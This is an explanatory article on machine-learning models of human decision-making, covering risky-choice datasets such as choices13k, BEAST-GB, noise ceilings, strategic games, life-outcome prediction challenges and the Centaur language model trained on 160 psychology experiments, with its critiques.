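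A short formula found by computer search can predict choices as well as some of these networks. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes an automated search that rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory from choices13k. One formula resembling prospect theory predicted the majority's choice in 82.4% of the problems, about the same as the neural version. The best formula values each gamble much as prospect theory does, but then uses only the advantage each has over the other, which is a simple form of context dependence.

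### What the unrestricted network had learned

The context-dependent network predicts choices well but does little to explain them. To find out what it had learned, Peterson and colleagues kept the form of prospect theory and let its utility and probability-weighting curves change with selected information. Predictions hardly improved when utility could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but they improved a great deal when it could depend on the payoffs in both gambles. Adding the probabilities made little further difference. People seem to judge a payoff largely by comparing it with the others on offer.

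The researchers then looked for problems on which a classic theory predicted choices much less accurately than the network, and two kinds stood out. In the first, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. In the second, one option was a likely loss and the other was very uncertain.

From this they built a "mixture of theories". It combines two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that is loss-averse, with two probability weightings, one accurate and one that inflates small chances. Two small networks set how much of each function to use, based on the gambles. If one gamble is plainly worse, the model instead predicts that a fixed share of people will choose it. The mixture picked the majority's choice in 84.15% of the problems, nearly as many as the unrestricted network, and needed less data. Which utility function it used depended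 most on the lowest and highest payoffs and the spread between outcomes.

When the mixture was adjusted to individual people, its mean squared error on their held-out choices averaged 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best hand-written version of prospect theory. The typical error was therefore about 24 percentage points instead of 25, a small improvement given the amount of data used.

Combining theories helps in other datasets too. He, Analytis and Bhatia (2022), in *The Wisdom of Model Crowds*, fitted 58 published models of risky choice separately to each of 825 people, using 76,910 choices from 19 earlier experiments. The best model mispredicted about 16% of a person's held-out choices for gambles with only gains and about 29% for gambles with both possible gains and losses, though the two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty.

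No model was best for everyone, but choosing a different model for each person did worse than using the single best model for everybody. Fifty or a hundred choices are evidently too few to identify reliably which model best fits a person. Averaging several models worked better, because their errors partly cancel. The best combination gave more accurate probabilities than the best single model for 72% of people in the gains experiments and 88% in the other experiments.

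These figures need some caution because Plonsky and colleagues later found that He and colleagues had linked the choices to the wrong problems in three of the 19 datasets. In a fourth, some people had faced the same problem more than once, so it could appear in both the training and the test data.

### Online workers and laboratory students

In most of these tests, the held-out problems came from the same experiment as the training problems. Peterson and colleagues repeated their main findings on 1,000 problems with new participants, but they recruited these people online as well.

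In 2024, a research group in Darmstadt tested networks on datasets they had not been trained on. A network trained on BEAST and then on the CPC15 students' choices had an error of 0.0053 on the CPC15 test problems but 0.0277 on held-out problems from choices13k. Networks trained on choices13k also lost accuracy on the CPC15 laboratory data, where they did worse than a random forest. The online choices13k dataset is far larger and its problems come from the same generator, so a network trained on it should have predicted the students' choices well if the two groups chose in the same way.

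The groups differed most when one option was clearly better. Suppose option A pays 96 with a probability of 90%, and 12 or 14 with 5% each. Option B pays 96 with a probability of 85%, 90 with 5% and 12 with 10%. A offers at least as good a chance as B of winning any given amount or more, so economists say A stochastically dominates B. In nearly all such problems in the laboratory data, at least 84% of choices went to the better option, but in choices13k the share was sometimes as low as 62%.

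The Darmstadt group suspected that the online workers chose more randomly than the students. They added two kinds of noise to the laboratory network's forecasts. Their model assumes that some workers guess and that the rest choose like the students but less decisively, so it shrinks the log-odds of the remaining workers' choices. The best fit had 27.6% of workers guessing and multiplied everyone else's log-odds by 0.62. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will take the better option, the shrinking lowers this to 86%, and including the guessers lowers it to 76%.

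These two numbers cut the network's error on choices13k from 0.0269 to 0.0149, closing more than half of the gap to networks trained on the online data. Noise is therefore a good explanation, though perhaps not the only one, since the students made 25 choices in each problem and had longer to learn from the results. The small number of workers per problem can't be the cause, because it makes the shares scatter more but doesn't pull them towards 50%.

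The finding also casts some doubt on the results of the most accurate models. Problems with a plainly worse option were among those on which the unrestricted network gained most, and the mixture of theories has a special rule for them. Part of that gain may come from learning how often Mechanical Turk workers click carelessly. Anyone using such a network to choose an offer for the students would have overestimated how many students would accept a bad deal.

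### BEAST-GB against the networks

Plonsky and colleagues tested BEAST-GB on the same 9,831 problems. Its error was 0.00842, compared with 0.0113 for the context-dependent network. They estimate that it captured 96.2% of the predictable variation, a measure called completeness, after allowing for sampling error in the observed shares. When they trained it on only 2% of the training data, or 176 problems, its error was 0.0111, slightly lower than that of the context-dependent network trained on all the data.

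Tests that removed parts of BEAST-GB largely reconcile this with the earlier result that a theory adds almost nothing once a network has seen the whole dataset. With the full training data, leaving out BEAST's own forecast made no significant difference, which fits the earlier result. Leaving out the psychological insights raised the error to 0.00877, and leaving out both raised it to 0.00915.

Even without behavioural theory, the decision trees beat the context-dependent network. About three quarters of BEAST-GB's lead over that network came from the trees and their plainer inputs, and about a quarter came from theory. A better network might also have narrowed the lead. The sparse network of 2019 had an error of 0.0091, but it was tested on all of choices13k, including the problems with unstated odds, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the others. The evidence that theory helps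 is much stronger for the 176 problems than for the full dataset.

With its original settings, BEAST captured 65.8% of the predictable variation in choices13k. Plonsky and colleagues refitted a variant of it to the online data, and this variant captured 88.3%, about as much as the context-dependent network. A theory written by hand can therefore match an unrestricted network on thousands of problems if it is also fitted to them.

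BEAST-GB generalized better to new settings than the Darmstadt group's networks did. It was tested on each of the 15 experiments in He and colleagues' collection after training on the other 14. For problems that appeared in more than one experiment, its predictions were more accurate than using people's choices on the same problems in other experiments, which was not true of any of the 53 older theories in the comparison. BEAST-GB captured 91.6% of the predictable variation on these problems.

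BEAST-GB's transfer test was easier than the one in the Darmstadt study. The 15 experiments came from several research groups, so BEAST-GB could learn what different settings had in common, and their gambles were all simple. The networks in the Darmstadt study had learned from real choices in only one setting. BEAST-GB's completeness also varied between the unseen experiments, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

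### From gambles to games

In a game, a player's payoff depends on what somebody else chooses, so the player also has to predict that choice. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar series of models for games between two people with two options each. The dataset covers 2,416 games, 17 times as many as the largest earlier collection, and contains 93,460 decisions by 4,673 people in the United States. Each person played 20 games online, faced a new opponent every time, and saw no results until the end.

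Suppose Ann chooses between A and B while Ben chooses between C and D. A pays Ann 30 if Ben chooses C and 10 if he chooses D. B pays her 15 if he chooses C and 20 if he chooses D. Ben gets 10 from C and 20 from D, whatever Ann does.

If Ann assumes that Ben is equally likely to choose either option, A is worth 20 to her on average and B is worth 17.5, so she chooses A. Game theorists call this level-1 reasoning. At level 2, she works out that Ben will choose D, so she picks B. B and D form the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching alone.

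People also make mistakes. The model that Zhu and colleagues started from calculates Ann's chance of choosing A with the same formula as the gamble networks, using the expected utilities of her two options as the values. If we ignore risk aversion, A's expected utility is 2.5 higher than B's for a level-1 Ann. She chooses A 92% of the time if η is 1, but only 62% if η is 0.2.

The researchers also trained an unrestricted network on the games and used it to measure each theory's completeness, which is the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that the theory achieves. A score of 100% would match the network's accuracy, which could be below the best possible. The Nash equilibrium scored 22%, and level-1 reasoning with mistakes and risk aversion scored 82%.

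That theory uses the same settings for every game. Zhu and colleagues next let a network adjust the settings for each game. With reasoning fixed at level 2, completeness rose to 96% when the network adjusted both the player's own noise and the noise the player expects from the opponent. Letting it adjust the depth of reasoning as well raised completeness to 97%.

People may well think further ahead in some games than in others, but accounting for this added only one point. How reliably they found their own best reply varied more between games.

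To find out what makes a game hard, the researchers related the fitted noise to features of the payoffs. Games were harder when they required more steps of reasoning or awkward trade-offs between the options, and the size, variability and inequality of the payoffs also mattered. The researchers used these features to calculate a complexity index for each game. In games with a high index, people's choices depended less on which option was worth more to them. Someone designing a game might exploit this by making a bad option hard to recognise, though nobody in the experiment was trying to influence the players.

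The index also held up in a second, preregistered experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people. Players took longer over games with a high index and felt less sure of their choices, but the correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24. The new games came from the same generator and the new players from the same online platform, so this was an easier test than the move from online workers to laboratory students.

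## How much of a choice can be predicted at all

BEAST-GB's completeness of 96.2% on choices13k depends on an estimate of the noise ceiling, which is how well a perfect model would do. Nobody knows the true chance that a person will take a gamble, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling from data as noisy as the data they test their models on.

### Estimating the ceiling

One way to estimate the limit is to ask people the same question twice, because a model given only the question can't be right both times if the answer changes. The result depends heavily on the delay. The students studied by Erev and colleagues repeated 87% of their choices, but they faced the same problem again immediately and may have remembered their answers. In Sifar and Srivastava's *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models* (2022), participants waited at least a week and changed about a third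 of their answers.

Another way to estimate the ceiling is to split the participants into random halves and correlate their choice shares. Each half's shares are noisier than the full group's because they come from fewer people, so using the uncorrected correlation sets the ceiling too low. The usual correction turns a correlation of r between the halves into 2r/(1 + r) for the full group, so 0.80 becomes 0.89. A perfect model's forecasts contain no noise, so their correlation with the full group's shares could reach the square root of 0.89, or 0.94.

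Neither method works if hardly any question is repeated. Researchers then train the most flexible model they can and treat its error as the lowest achievable. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes this as a proxy. Zhu and colleagues calculated their completeness scores for games this way. The flexible model may also miss patterns, especially if it has little data, which makes the theory being tested look more complete than it is. Language models trained on human choices can also be used to estimate the lowest achievable error, but Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trust these estimates only for the kinds of task in the training data.

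### Prospect theory's 95%

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define completeness as

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − irreducible error)

The irreducible error is the error that the best possible model would still make with the same inputs. The formula was applied to data that Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper collected from 179 students in Zurich. The students valued each of 50 gambles by stating the lowest certain payment they would prefer to it.

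The baseline model predicted that students would value each gamble at its expected value, and its mean squared error was 103.81. Prospect theory's error was 67.38. To estimate the irreducible error, the researchers built a lookup table that predicts each answer from the average of other answers to the same gamble, and its error was 65.58. Prospect theory's completeness is therefore (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23, or 95%. Expected utility theory had an error of 99.67, so its completeness was 11%.

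The forecasts were still far from individual students' answers. Even the lookup table typically missed by about 8 units of money, because the students valued the same gamble differently. The 95% means only that a better formula with the same inputs could improve the forecasts very little.

In another task, people made up sequences of eight coin flips that were supposed to look random, and the models predicted the last flip from the first seven. The best theory had an error of 0.2492, against 0.25 for always guessing 50%. Even the lookup table only reduced the error to 0.2441, so the theory achieved 14% of the table's improvement over guessing. A table that used only the number of heads so far achieved 59%, which suggests that the theories had missed something simple.

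A lookup table predicts accurately only when it has many answers to each question. When Fudenberg and colleagues kept a random tenth of the Zurich data, about 18 answers per gamble, the table's error rose to 69.47. That is higher than prospect theory's error on the full data, so a researcher with a small sample could easily conclude that a theory was more than 100% complete.

How complete a theory is also depends on the problems used to test it. One theory of play in games in practice always predicted the level-1 choice, which is the best reply to an opponent who picks at random. It was 68% complete on a broad set of games, and 97% complete on games where that choice was much better than the others against such an opponent.

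A theory can also score well by being flexible enough to fit almost anything. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) generated random valuations of the Zurich gambles that obeyed only basic rules, such as preferring more money to less. Prospect theory fitted most of these quite well too.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, therefore tested the theory on the gambles over gains using parameter values from earlier studies rather than fitting it to the students' choices. The theory kept 66% of its completeness, so about a third of its success came from fitting. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, report that a version with just two adjustable parameters performed nearly as well on these data as language models and a general-purpose model for tables of data, so these more flexible models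 captured little that the theory misses.

### The puzzle of excess predictability

Sifar and Srivastava read the Zurich analysis as implying that no model with the same inputs could cut prospect theory's error by more than about 5%. But neural networks such as those of Peterson and colleagues had cut that error by nearly half on other data.

Sifar and Srivastava gave 58 unpaid volunteers from a university campus 60 choice problems over three weeks, and each volunteer faced half of the problems twice. The shares choosing the riskier option in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.85 and a mean squared difference of 0.0116. Several published models had matched the datasets they were tested on more closely than that. Sifar and Srivastava argue that a model can't really predict people better than their own repeated choices do. They suspect that the models had overfitted to peculiarities of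 particular datasets, partly because researchers kept reusing the same test data.

Most of the puzzle disappears when both errors are on the same scale. The Zurich figures measure errors on single answers, while the networks' figures measure errors on shares, where most of the disagreement between people has averaged out. Fudenberg and colleagues proved in their 2020 paper that a model's error on single answers is the irreducible error plus its squared error on the true averages. For prospect theory in Zurich, the total error was 67.38 and the irreducible error was 65.58, which leaves only 1.80 for the squared error on the averages. A network that halved that 1.80 would reduce the total error by just 1.3%. A model can therefore get much better at predicting averages while its error on single answers barely changes.

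Sifar and Srivastava knew that the two kinds of data weren't directly comparable, so they ran the retest. But the retest doesn't show how accurately group shares can be predicted at best, because only about 29 people faced each problem twice. The participants' consistency score was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which implies that they changed about 34% of their answers. Each change moves the difference between the sessions up or down by one person. If the changes were random, the expected mean squared difference would be 0.34/29 = 0.0117, almost exactly the observed value. With ten times as many people, it would be about 0.0012, so group shares can be very stable even when individuals often change their answers.

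CPC18 was a blind test, so reuse of test data can't explain the best competition results either. BEAST-GB's error there was 0.0057, half the retest figure. The error could be that low because about 100 people chose several times on each problem, which made the observed shares more reliable.

Sifar and Srivastava have a stronger case when it comes to new groups of people, because a model can predict one group's choices nearly as well as is possible and fall well short of that for another. A model that won a 2010 competition had an error of 0.0099 on the choices it was fitted to, but 0.023 on their volunteers' choices. In all 21 problems where at least 85% of the original participants had made the same choice, the volunteers were closer to an even split. Some of that difference is expected when extreme results are selected, but it resembles the gap between laboratory students and Mechanical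 Turk workers.

### A ceiling for whom?

In the retest, people's own earlier answers matched their later choices better than models did. The consistency score was 0.32 for the earlier answers, but only 0.08 to 0.14 for models fitted to one session and compared with choices in the other. A person's earlier answers contain information about their choices that the description of the problem does not.

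Fudenberg and colleagues tested how much such information improves predictions. They sorted the Zurich students into three groups by their answers to five gambles and made a separate lookup table for each group. On new students and the other 45 gambles, these tables had an error of 55.45, compared with 65.58 for a single table for everyone. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different parts of the data, but about 10 points of supposedly irreducible error seem to have been differences between people that could be detected from five answers. Prospect theory, fitted separately to each group, had an error of 57.14 and remained about 95% complete.

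A noise ceiling is therefore a limit for models with particular inputs. The ceiling is higher for a model given a person's past choices than for one given only the offer, but the extra information may not improve its predictions, as in CPC18's individual track.

### 82.8 million moves

A flexible model gives a more convincing estimate of how predictable choices are when it has learned from a lot of data. In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) studied 4-in-a-row, a relative of noughts and crosses played on a board of four rows and nine columns. Their data were 82.8 million moves that 1.2 million players made against a computer opponent in a mobile app. Most positions after the early game occurred only once, so a table of the moves people had made in each position would have been useless. The researchers instead trained 25 networks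 of different sizes, enlarging them until predictions for held-out games stopped improving.

The largest network predicted 41.7% of moves correctly, with a negative log-likelihood of 1.87. A hand-written model that looks several moves ahead predicted 34.9% correctly, with a negative log-likelihood of 2.17. These log-likelihoods mean that the network typically assigned a probability of about 15% to the move the player made, and the hand-written model assigned about 11%.

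Kuperwajs and colleagues used this gap to improve their theory. The hand-written model's top prediction was wrong in 2.7 million test positions. Many of the moves it missed were slips that no model could have predicted, so the researchers looked at the positions where the model's predictions differed most from the network's. They found that the model often failed to account for an opponent's immediate threat to win, and that players liked to open in the corners for no strategic reason. Adjusting the model for both closed about a tenth of the gap.

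The plateau is good evidence that larger networks of the same type would not predict much better, though a different design might. It is also a limit on predicting anonymous players, since the network was given the board but not who was playing or how they had played before. The network predicted strong players better than weak ones, who make more random mistakes, so information about skill would probably have helped.

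### From the laboratory to life

In these experiments, people choose soon after seeing the problem, and the model has much of the same information. Life outcomes, however, can depend on years of events that nobody recorded. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. Prediction error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique.

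One outcome the teams tried to predict was school grades at age 15. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that they had 2,121 children to learn from and 12,942 variables about each child, collected between birth and age nine. The best entry had an R² of 0.19, where 0 is no better than predicting the average grade for everyone and 1 is perfect prediction.

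A higher score may be possible. Lundberg and colleagues distinguish irreducible error from learning error, which arises when a model has not found the true pattern in its inputs. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations of answers, so data on 2,121 children could not reveal every pattern.

But interviews with 40 of the families suggested that much of the error was unavoidable for any model. One girl's father died after the last survey the teams could use, her mother became depressed, and the girl began to struggle at school. A boy spent the one term that counted taking online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. The best model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for him, and he got 1.75.

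*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects that error is "irreducible" only relative to a given set of information. It points to administrative records and newer AI methods that are beginning to allow much higher accuracy. A Dutch challenge has since tested this, as Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues report in *Births are difficult to predict* (2026). In the challenge, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some models were trained on survey data with known outcomes for 987 people, and others on government register data for about 4 million people.

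The teams' score, F1, combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. A perfect model scores 1. The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier, but the survey model still scored higher after adjustment for this, at 0.63. The register model gained little from training on more than about 100,000 people. A transformer trained on life histories and a language model, both more advanced than the winning ensemble of decision trees, each scored slightly lower, at 0.57.

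Sivak and colleagues estimated the ceiling by simulating human reproduction. They assumed that a model knew everyone's age, partnership status and true intentions, and left conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure to chance. The ceiling was 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey and 0.88 to 0.96 for the registers, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The real ceiling is probably lower, since the simulation leaves out chance events such as meeting a partner or losing a job. But better medical data might help predict some of the events it treats as random.

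The Dutch results weaken the argument that the American teams failed mainly because they had too few families. A more informative question helped most. A simple model that used only people's answers about whether and when they intended to have children scored 0.64 on the survey data, and 62% of the submitted survey models did no better.

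## Centaur: a language model trained on 160 psychology experiments

Each model described so far predicts one kind of decision, such as a choice between gambles (BEAST-GB) or a move in 4-in-a-row (the network trained on 82.8 million moves). In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to build a single model for any experiment that researchers can describe in words. They created this model, Centaur, by further training an existing language model on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments.

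### Experiments written out as text

The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They cover slot-machine games, memory tests, category learning, planning and gambling, and they include choices13k and the CPC18 data. Binz and colleagues looked for experiments that had public records of every choice and would lose little when turned into text, then converted them by hand. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what appeared on the screen, the keys the person pressed and any feedback.

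The supplement to the Centaur paper prints part of a transcript from an experiment in which 85 people learned to sort shapes into two categories, E and K. The instructions explain that there is a rule to discover from feedback. After that, the transcript repeats one pattern: "You see a big black square. You press <<K>>", followed by the correct category. The first six entries, set out as a table, are:

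| Shape on the screen | Key pressed | Correct category |
|---|---|---|
| Big black square | K | K |
| Small black triangle | K | E |
| Big white triangle | E | K |
| Small white triangle | E | E |
| Small white square | E | E |
| Small black square | K | E |

The rule is that big shapes belong to K and small ones to E. This person got 13 of the first 16 shapes wrong and 22 of the last 23 right. To predict the next key press, a model must account for which shape is on the screen and how much of the rule this person has worked out.

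### Training on the keys people pressed

Centaur's starting point was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Binz and colleagues kept Llama's own weights fixed and added a pair of small matrices to each layer. Where a layer had multiplied its input X by a weight matrix W, it now computed

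Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ has eight columns, L₂ has eight rows, and α sets the size of the addition. If W had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it would contain a million weights, and L₁ and L₂ would contain 16,000 in total. Across the whole model, the added weights came to 0.15% of the original number.

Training changed only these additions, and the loss covered only the participants' responses. At the second shape in the table, for example, the model takes all the text before the key press as input and assigns a probability to K. Training then adjusts the small matrices to raise that probability. The loss does not include the model's predictions of which shape comes next. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor, and longer training led to overfitting.

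### New people in familiar experiments

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Its average negative log-likelihood (NLL) was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a collection of 14 domain-specific models, such as prospect theory for gambles and learning rules for slot machines. So Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person did, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the domain-specific models. It beat the domain-specific models in all but one experiment.

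The comparison somewhat favored Centaur. Researchers usually fit a domain-specific model to each person, but here each of those models used the same settings for everybody, while Centaur could adapt to a person's earlier choices. The domain-specific models also weren't always the strongest available. For choices13k and CPC18, the comparison model was a version of prospect theory, which is weaker than BEAST-GB. For the memory tests, it was little more than a table of how often people gave each answer when a particular answer was right.

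On two tasks, Centaur's advantage over the domain-specific models came from having the same person's earlier choices as input. On choices13k, and on an experiment about smaller payments now or larger ones later, it did better than the usual estimate of the noise ceiling, which assumes that a model sees only the current problem. When Binz and colleagues showed Centaur each problem on its own, it did about as well as the domain-specific models and reached roughly half of the estimated ceiling. The entrants in CPC18's individual track had gained nothing from people's earlier choices, but they had to forecast problems for which they had none of the person's choices.

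### Unfamiliar experiments

Three out-of-distribution tests moved Centaur progressively further from its training data.

| Change from the training data | Centaur (NLL) | Llama (NLL) | Domain-specific model (NLL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The first test used the two-step task, in which an initial choice leads to one of two places and a second choice there may earn a reward. Psych-101 includes versions about spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure, but the test version was about magic carpets. Centaur's lead over the domain-specific model was 0.10, slightly smaller than on familiar experiments.

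The second was a three-option slot-machine task called Maggie's farm. Psych-101 includes tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The domain-specific model, with settings fitted to a two-option task, did little better than guessing, which would score ln 3, or 1.10. Llama easily beat the domain-specific model without seeing any of the training data, so most of Centaur's large lead over that model reflects how badly it transferred to the new task.

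For the third test, people answered logical reasoning questions based on the American law school admission test. Psych-101 has nothing on logical reasoning. Centaur typically gave 19% to the answer a person chose, against 15% for Llama. The extra training therefore helped even here, but the forecasts were poor. (Scores in different rows of the table aren't comparable, because the tasks have different numbers of possible answers.)

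Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on six more kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games. It predicted people's behavior better than Llama did in all six, though in one, a long sequence of linked decisions, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The ability to predict new kinds of experiment seems to depend on model size. Oh and Gobet trained smaller models on Psych-101 that matched Centaur on held-out participants, but their performance varied widely on experiments from Psych-201, the larger successor to Psych-101.

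### Using Centaur to repair a theory

No one can read Centaur's billions of weights as a theory, but Binz and colleagues used the model to improve a readable theory of how participants in an experiment chose between two products. Four experts had each rated every product good or bad, and some were more reliable than others.

The researchers first gave the transcripts to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, and asked it to explain what the participants were doing. It suggested, among other things, that people pick the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula, which fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. The formula scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which measures misfit and adds a penalty for each adjustable number. Centaur scored 72.5, and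 lower is better, so the formula was missing some predictable pattern in the choices.

The researchers then examined the ten choices on which Centaur most outperformed the formula. In all ten, the participant had chosen the product that had fewer good ratings but was recommended by a more reliable expert. Suppose experts 1 and 4 like product A, experts 2, 3 and 4 like product B, and expert 1 is the most reliable. The formula always favours B, because B has three good ratings and A has two.

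The revised formula blends the two considerations. It values a product at

σ × (ratings weighted 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

With these weights, A is worth 1.125σ + 2(1 − σ) and B is worth 0.875σ + 3(1 − σ). A is worth more if σ is above 0.8, so someone who puts enough weight on the best expert will choose A. This formula scored 71.7, as good as Centaur. Analysis using the original set of strategies had suggested that people add up ratings weighted by reliability, but the new comparison favoured a mixture of two simpler rules.

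Kuperwajs and colleagues found the flaws in their model of 4-in-a-row in much the same way, but they needed millions of moves to train a network for that one game, whereas the product experiment had fewer than 100 participants. The method still needs to be tested on new people, because the researchers appear to have scored the revised formula on the same choices they had used to revise it.

### The shortcut objection

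Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in people's past choices. For example, people playing slot machines often press the same key again, so a model could predict many of their choices without any information about the machines. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could beat domain-specific models when they showed it no task, and that it did worse than those models on other tasks once they removed the past choices.

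Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made three changes to the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In the first version, they deleted the instructions. In the second, they deleted everything except the keys, which would reduce the table of shapes to K, K, E, E, E, K. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J.

Centaur still beat the domain-specific models on two of the four tasks when it was given only the keys, and on all four when the instructions were missing or false. Every alteration made its predictions significantly worse than with the full text, so it was using some of the information Liu and Ding had removed. They conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

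The order to press J is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because Centaur predicts what a recorded person did next, and the people in these transcripts had plainly not been pressing J every time. A sensible human forecaster would also have ignored the order after a few rounds. The results with only the keys are harder to dismiss, because the models that Centaur outperformed had the full details of the task. But the four tasks were those where Centaur had its biggest lead, and they may be unusually easy to predict from past choices.

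### Masking the transcripts

Oh and Gobet's test, published in August 2026, covered many more tasks. They used eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101 in the same way as Centaur, and cut the transcripts down in three stages. First they deleted the instructions. Then they also hid what people saw and were told, so that "a big black square" would become "a shape", but kept the sentence layout. Finally they left only the keys pressed. The last two versions included a minimal note on the available keys.

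They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each cut:

retention = (ln k − NLL after the cut) / (ln k − NLL before it)

Here k is the number of possible responses, and ln k is the score for guessing. The table gives the average retention over 27 experiments. The last column applies these averages to an imaginary task with two possible responses, where guessing would score 0.69 and the NLL before any cuts is 0.44.

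| What the model reads | Average retention | NLL in the imaginary task |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| No instructions | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Content hidden | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Only the keys pressed | −0.26 | 0.76 |

Hiding the content accounted for 75.7% of the total loss and pushed the models below chance, meaning they were often confident and wrong. Deleting the instructions accounted for 12.5%, and removing the sentence layout for 11.7%. A model that had learned to rely only on past choices would have kept its accuracy after all three changes.

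Another test shuffled the order of earlier events in two experiments. In one, people repeatedly picked the odd one out of three objects, and each set was independent of the last. Shuffling barely changed the models' predictions. In the other, people chose between payments now or later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling did change the predictions in that experiment. The models had evidently learned to use order only in the task where it matters, although two tasks are a small sample.

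These results rebut the shortcut objection as a general account of what such models learn, but not for every task. In two of Oh and Gobet's experiments, which Xie and Zhu had also examined, the models kept their accuracy when given only past choices. The negative averages may also understate how much past choices reveal. The models weren't trained on masked transcripts, so the unfamiliar text could have caused some of their errors. Training a model on the keys alone would more fairly measure how well habits can predict behaviour.

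Both teams found that models trained on Psych-101 lose fairly little accuracy without the experiment's instructions, probably because the rest of a transcript usually makes the task clear. That gives little reason to trust Centaur to predict how two groups will differ when they see the same screens but get different instructions. Someone trying to influence people by rewording a request would need a model that predicts such differences accurately.

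### A model without a theory

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues praise Psych-101 as a resource but raise other objections to Centaur, including that it lacks the basic limits of a human mind. According to O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, Bowers's team got Centaur to recall up to 256 digits, while people can commonly remember about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond, far faster than any person.

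A language model can look back at every digit in its input, so it doesn't need to remember them as a person does. Psych-101 includes a digit-span experiment, but training on people's answers evidently didn't teach Centaur a general limit on memory. The masking tests by Oh and Gobet can't settle this objection, because a model may depend on the content of a task and still use it in ways that no human could.

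The reaction times Centaur produces when asked for them are less damaging to it as a predictor of choices, because it was never trained on timings. Its uncertainty about a choice was still a good guide to how long people took. In an analysis of nearly four million responses, Binz and colleagues explained 87% of the variation in response times using Centaur's uncertainty, compared with 77% using that of the domain-specific models.

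Bowers and colleagues also argue that predicting behavior isn't the same as explaining it. Oh and Gobet agree that these models are not theories of cognition, because they propose no mechanism for how people choose. They would use the models to estimate the noise ceiling for each choice, so that theorists can see where there is more to explain. In the product experiment, for example, the researchers used Centaur to find the choices that the formula should have predicted, then got the explanation by revising a suggestion from DeepSeek-R1.

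For someone trying to influence people, Centaur's lack of human limits would be a bigger problem than its failure to explain human decisions, because a search for effective inputs might find an unusual one that works on Centaur but not on people.

### Predicting the next choice or simulating a whole session

In the prediction tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time, using the person's actual earlier choices as input. In a simulation, it starts with only the instructions and the first screen. Its own choices then take the place of the person's, so nothing corrects its errors.

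A model can be good at predicting a person's next choice but useless at simulating how that person would play. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds, the machines swap. A person who is paying attention changes machines soon after the swap and otherwise mostly stays put. A model that nearly always repeats the person's last choice will predict this behaviour well, missing little more than the switch. But if the model plays alone, it will tend to stay with its first machine whatever the payouts.

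Centaur showed some of this weakness. Its predictions on the task were better than Llama's, but when Namazova and colleagues let it play by itself, it responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine throughout. Llama adapted more realistically. The players in this test were simulated with a standard learning formula, so the test doesn't directly compare Centaur with people.

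Binz and colleagues had also run simulations, with more favourable results. They used the horizon task, in which people make four forced choices between two slot machines and then either one or six free choices. Trying the less familiar machine first makes more sense with six free choices, because there is time to use what it reveals. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points in simulation, compared with 52.8 for people, and it seemed to explore about as much as they did. In the two-step task, its simulated players used a mix of strategies similar to that of real players.

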